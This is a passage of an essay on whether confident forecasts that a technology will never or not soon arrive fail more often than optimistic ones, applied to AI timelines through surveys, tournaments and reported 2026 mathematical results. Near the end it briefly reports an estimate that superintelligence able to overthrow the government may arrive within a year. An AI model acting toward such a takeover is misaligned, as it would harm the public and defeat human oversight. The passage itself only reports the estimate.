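Only one study in this group made equal numbers of both kinds of forecast. Kott and Perconti describe how researchers in 1981 predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Kott and Perconti don't report how many of the five errors were predictions that something would not occur. That number would hardly settle the question anyway, since chance alone would split the five errors four to one or more unevenly nearly three times in ten.

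Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this literature in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that we can learn very little from it, partly because forecasters rarely say how confident they are. A 50% success rate could therefore mean good calibration or terrible overconfidence. We also can't tell how hard the forecasts were, because nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time. Difficulty matters a great deal for denials, since a forecaster could build an excellent record by predicting every year that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.

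Vague wording adds to the problem. One of the few denials Muehlhauser quotes is a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000, and he asks what counts as large or significant. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. Several people have built one, so a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, while a forecast that they would be commonplace failed. Someone who said in 1960 that we would never have flying cars was therefore right or wrong depending on what they meant by "have".

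Nobody has shown that "never" fails more often than "soon". Wise found no difference, and most of the other counts lack the predictions of "never" that a comparison needs. In most counts, more than half of the confident forecasts that a technology would arrive were wrong. Kott and Perconti's own study is an exception. They had army scientists assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about information technology again did better than the rest.

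### Failed optimism

The most famous failed optimists worked on AI. In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser traced many of their forecasts to the original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

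Quotations used to show failed optimism can be as misleading as those used to show failed pessimism, and two of the most quoted are weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Minsky's supposed promise of a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years" comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. There are other reasons to doubt the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon.

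A 1972 survey is better evidence than either collection, because it recorded the pessimists too. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists predicted when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. No such system existed in 2022, so the largest group was right, although they had made the sort of forecast that Muehlhauser criticised in 2012. This counts as only one success, because they were all answering the same question. The survey also didn't record how sure they were. Still, lists of predictions rarely include pessimists who were right.

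Muehlhauser also changed his mind about Hubert Dreyfus, whom he had listed among the failed pessimists in 2013. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report himself, he judged its criticisms of the AI methods of the time largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. When Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, he generally meant a computer programmed with those methods, so his objection, like Rutherford's, was to one approach.

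Some denials may come true partly because people believe them. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. The committee was right about the near future, but nobody knows what the money would have achieved. Similarly, a commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* wrote that a physicist with an expensive fusion experiment is less likely to get a grant from an agency that thinks fusion is impossible within fifty years.

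Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper examined a larger set of AI forecasts, 95 of them with dates. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and experts and non-experts gave much the same answers. Earlier forecasts that had already proved wrong were similar. However, the dated forecasts exclude anyone who said "never". In 2016 Muehlhauser, whose former institute had hired contractors to assemble the original collection, examined 65 individual forecasts from it and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also pointed out that most early AI papers gave no timetable, possibly because researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

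Outside AI, Kahn and Wiener's worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrongly predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining lifespan would stop shrinking. Luu's *futurist predictions* shows that Kurzweil started from a rise of almost half a year per year, when the American figure was about 0.2 years. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same list of predictions and got 7%.

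Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found none with a good record. The only perfect score went to Bryan Caplan, an economist Luu added from memory, who mostly makes conservative predictions and bets against other people's bold ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the invented example. When most bold forecasts fail, saying "no" is an easy way to be right, but it doesn't help anyone identify the forecasts that will succeed.

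In *Futurism's Track Record*, a 2014 LessWrong post, Muehlhauser gave his impression that the educated elite of any period almost always greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility far better but are often too optimistic about timing. A commenter who had read a book-length survey of old predictions replied that too much optimism was the more common error. Both views are impressions, and Muehlhauser said that a proper survey would be expensive. They needn't conflict, because a technology that takes sixty years to arrive proves wrong both those who said "never" and those who said "within twenty years", as AI did to Polya and Simon respectively.

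### When a confident denial is sound

The best basis for calling something impossible is a proof. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. But the proof covers only those tools, just as the argument against graphene covered only loose sheets, and someone using other tools can draw the square.

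An expert who can't prove that a technology is impossible can still base a denial on a well-tested model in which known methods fall far short. Very fast space travel is an example. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with its final speed divided by the speed of its exhaust. A chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so for it to reach even a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass would have to be a number with about 2,900 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Better engines won't close that gap as long as they burn chemical fuel.

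That argument rules out only one kind of rocket. A stronger one sets a minimum energy that any method of propulsion must supply. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, roughly three-quarters of what the world uses in a year. This justifies great confidence that nobody will launch such a ship in the next few decades. It doesn't justify "never", because a civilisation that used a thousand times as much energy as we do could supply that energy.

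Few denials about AI have rested on such a firm minimum, but some gave good reasons for doubt over a limited period. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered the attempt to build intelligence by imitating the brain's nerve cells. He noted that the brain had about ten billion of them while the largest simulated networks had a few thousand, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion even if they had them. He thought the approach had a long-range future but expected nothing spectacular "within the next decade or two" without a real breakthrough in understanding the brain. Neural networks produced nothing spectacular in the next twenty years, but they are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI.

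## Do confident claims that advanced AI is far off deserve the same doubt?

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky made the fullest case that confident claims that advanced AI is far off deserve the same doubt. He was answering people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was closer. They expected some future event to show everyone when to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

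The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when they hear one because they won't look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would make it socially safe to react.

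### What "fifty years" means

Yudkowsky thought that when researchers say AGI is fifty years away, they often mean "I don't see how to do it", as Wilbur Wright did in 1901. He argued that a researcher's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide, because breakthroughs depend on what the best-informed people know, and most researchers are not among them, and because tools improve quickly. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate today to be able to do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years.

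The obvious objection is that AI's founders had promised it far too soon. Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing against confidence in either direction. He accepted that people had also said "fifty years" sixty years earlier, and had been right. He guessed that the best forecasters said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether the event was a day or decades away.

That answer weakens one of his own arguments. A commenter on the essay imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and that forecast is still correct just before the one comes up. Similarly, someone who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year will still expect an average wait of fifty years right up to the year it arrives. A long estimate made shortly before the event therefore need not be a mistake, unless the forecaster treats the average as a lower bound, as Muehlhauser's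 scientists may have done.

### The two-year question

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where a recent result had been 50% to 60%.

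A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. People get these right without noticing any ambiguity, while guessing scores 50%. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a test because the answers seemed to require common sense.

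The two-year claim held. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that about a year remained, so the deadline was around the end of 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes a timeline in which the best score on the standard collection was 72.5% in May 2019. Another team reached 89.0% on a related set in June, and a third reached 90.1% on the standard collection in November. Progress before the deadline is less clear. Yudkowsky pointed to a 2017 paper that reported up to 70%, whereas *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. Either way, the expert was right by less than a year and would have been wrong to say "five years".

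Solving the schemas meant less than their designers had hoped. Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them by email in February 2011 that people would find clever brute-force methods without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the designers, conclude that he was right. Yudkowsky similarly argued that Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory showed partly that computers were improving and partly that chess was easier than people had thought. Forecasters can therefore correctly predict when AI will achieve something and still misjudge how much closer it brings AGI.

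The panel's silence also proves less than Yudkowsky wanted. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving by some date. No expert could name one that certainly won't arrive, yet the chance of having all ten is only 11%. So an expert can have good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by then without being able to rule out any single ability. The weak point in this argument is the assumption of independence, since one general method may supply many abilities at once. Something like this happened in late 2022, when ChatGPT reached five of the milestones in a survey of AI researchers.

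### Forecasts that people wrote down in advance

Katja Grace ran that survey, first in 2016 with 352 researchers and again in the summer of 2022. It asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median answers with events up to 2023. The 2016 group had put six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median dates and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine three months after the survey, though the group had put them four to ten years away. The group also predicted that AI would first win at top-level poker in 2027, but an AI had already done so in 2019.

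The nine-to-nil count is weak evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none of the forecasts could have proved too optimistic by 2023. Better evidence is that eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance of happening. With 32 milestones, a well-calibrated group should have had about three such surprises at most.

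Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical median date in the second was three years later than in the first. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In 2016, researchers' median estimate was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they weren't basing their answers on a model of progress. A commenter gave a less damning explanation. The researchers asked about occupations had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult ones, the commenter argued, and would naturally have put "all of them" later still.

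The 2016 survey contains large errors in both directions. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026, about forty years earlier. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which was at least five years too early. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that AI would fold laundry at roughly human speed the following year.

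Forecasters competing for prize money made a similar mix of errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, weighted by past accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. But the computing questions concerned supercomputers used mostly for work other than AI, so those errors are weak evidence of excessive optimism about AI itself. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the possible range as equally likely, which is a poor result by the site's usual standards.

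The clearest underestimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, describes the design in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-term questions. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

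In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These count for less than four independent misses because they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. But according to a review in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters also underestimated progress by the widest margin in contests that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. They still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

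General pessimism doesn't explain this, because the participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

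People who expected AGI soon also made errors in both directions. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030, forecast where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
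| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting the coming year than people who expected them later. We therefore can't use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-range date to believe.

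### Two problems that nobody could date

*Overconfident Pessimism* has a footnote distinguishing insight from grind, which gives the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP as examples of problems where nobody could predict when a solution would come. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

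People did not know how near the apparent AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was, even the evening before. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson rightly replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more and mentioned a partial result that AI had already proved, but he gave no date.

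The mathematician and blogger Bill Gasarch openly reports two wrong guesses about when another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, would be solved. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) writes that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was much too early. In January 2026 he expected it to take another ten to twenty years, but by his account AI proved it in about seven months.

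The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A day later, OpenAI showed that the fewest steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^(9/4). Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the answer was *n*^2.

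In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had never expected that proving the exponent for multiplication exceeds 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In 2012, a commenter offered Muehlhauser the rule of thumb that a problem is probably far from solved if simpler related problems are too. Aaronson's reasoning reverses this rule, because the simpler problems have now been solved. But Yudkowsky's point about chess applies here too, since the multiplication problem may have been easier than Aaronson thought.

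Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, disagrees. In December 2026 he still believed that P ≠ NP but saw no good approach, and stood by an old prediction that neither man nor machine would find a proof in his lifetime. Fortnow (2026) had given a reason a month earlier in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, arguing that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Researchers have proved that some families of existing techniques can't settle the question, which supports the need for new ones, but no comparable result supports the claim that AI won't find them on its own. In the same post, Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and failed to imagine that within five years it would be finding proofs itself.

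### How soon, as of late 2026

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The question is still open. If the chance were the same every year, 1% over eight years would imply a median wait of about 550 years, and 9% would imply about 60. Superforecasters could defend such a low number only if they knew of obstacles that would take most of the decade to overcome.

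Matthews, who once thought powerful AI was remote, explains why in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, Matthews dismissed the subject because mainstream scientists and insurers seemed unworried, and because anything that resembled futurism seemed frivolous. Neither was a reason to think the technology would take long. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, and has come to trust the people who took AI seriously early on. That is reasonable up to a point, but this group stands out because it was right about one big question, so its success there may overstate how reliable it is on others.

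Patel had a better reason for expecting a wait. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where models went from struggling with school contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because labs can test whether a method works and don't need deep theory.

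So Patel has almost entirely given up a lower bound, and has explained why. His new view is still confident about the upper bound of 2030. That bound depends on AI research resembling mathematics in which a proof is either valid or not, and on automated research speeding up progress enormously. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is less certain but allows for even earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence able to overthrow the government.

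Erdil doubts the speed-up. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, because he sees too little evidence that AI could keep making itself much better on a fixed supply of computing power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him on Patel's podcast, thinks AI will more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

Erdil's view is cautious, but it isn't the pessimism that Muehlhauser criticised. If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 2040 would imply only about a 10% chance before 2029. The comparison is rough because full automation and surpassing every expert are different events, but Erdil clearly accepts a real chance that the change will come early. Both men also made predictions that will soon be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects the laundry-folding robots and AI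 that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI affects society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A step of known length is a much better basis for a lower bound than not seeing how something could be done. However, it supports a claim about when patients will benefit, not about when AGI will exist. They also don't treat the length of trials as fixed, since they want to find ways of making them faster.

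Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's capability on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. This is their most direct disagreement with Patel. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The rejections show that agents in 2026 could not yet do this work, but not when they will be able to. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.
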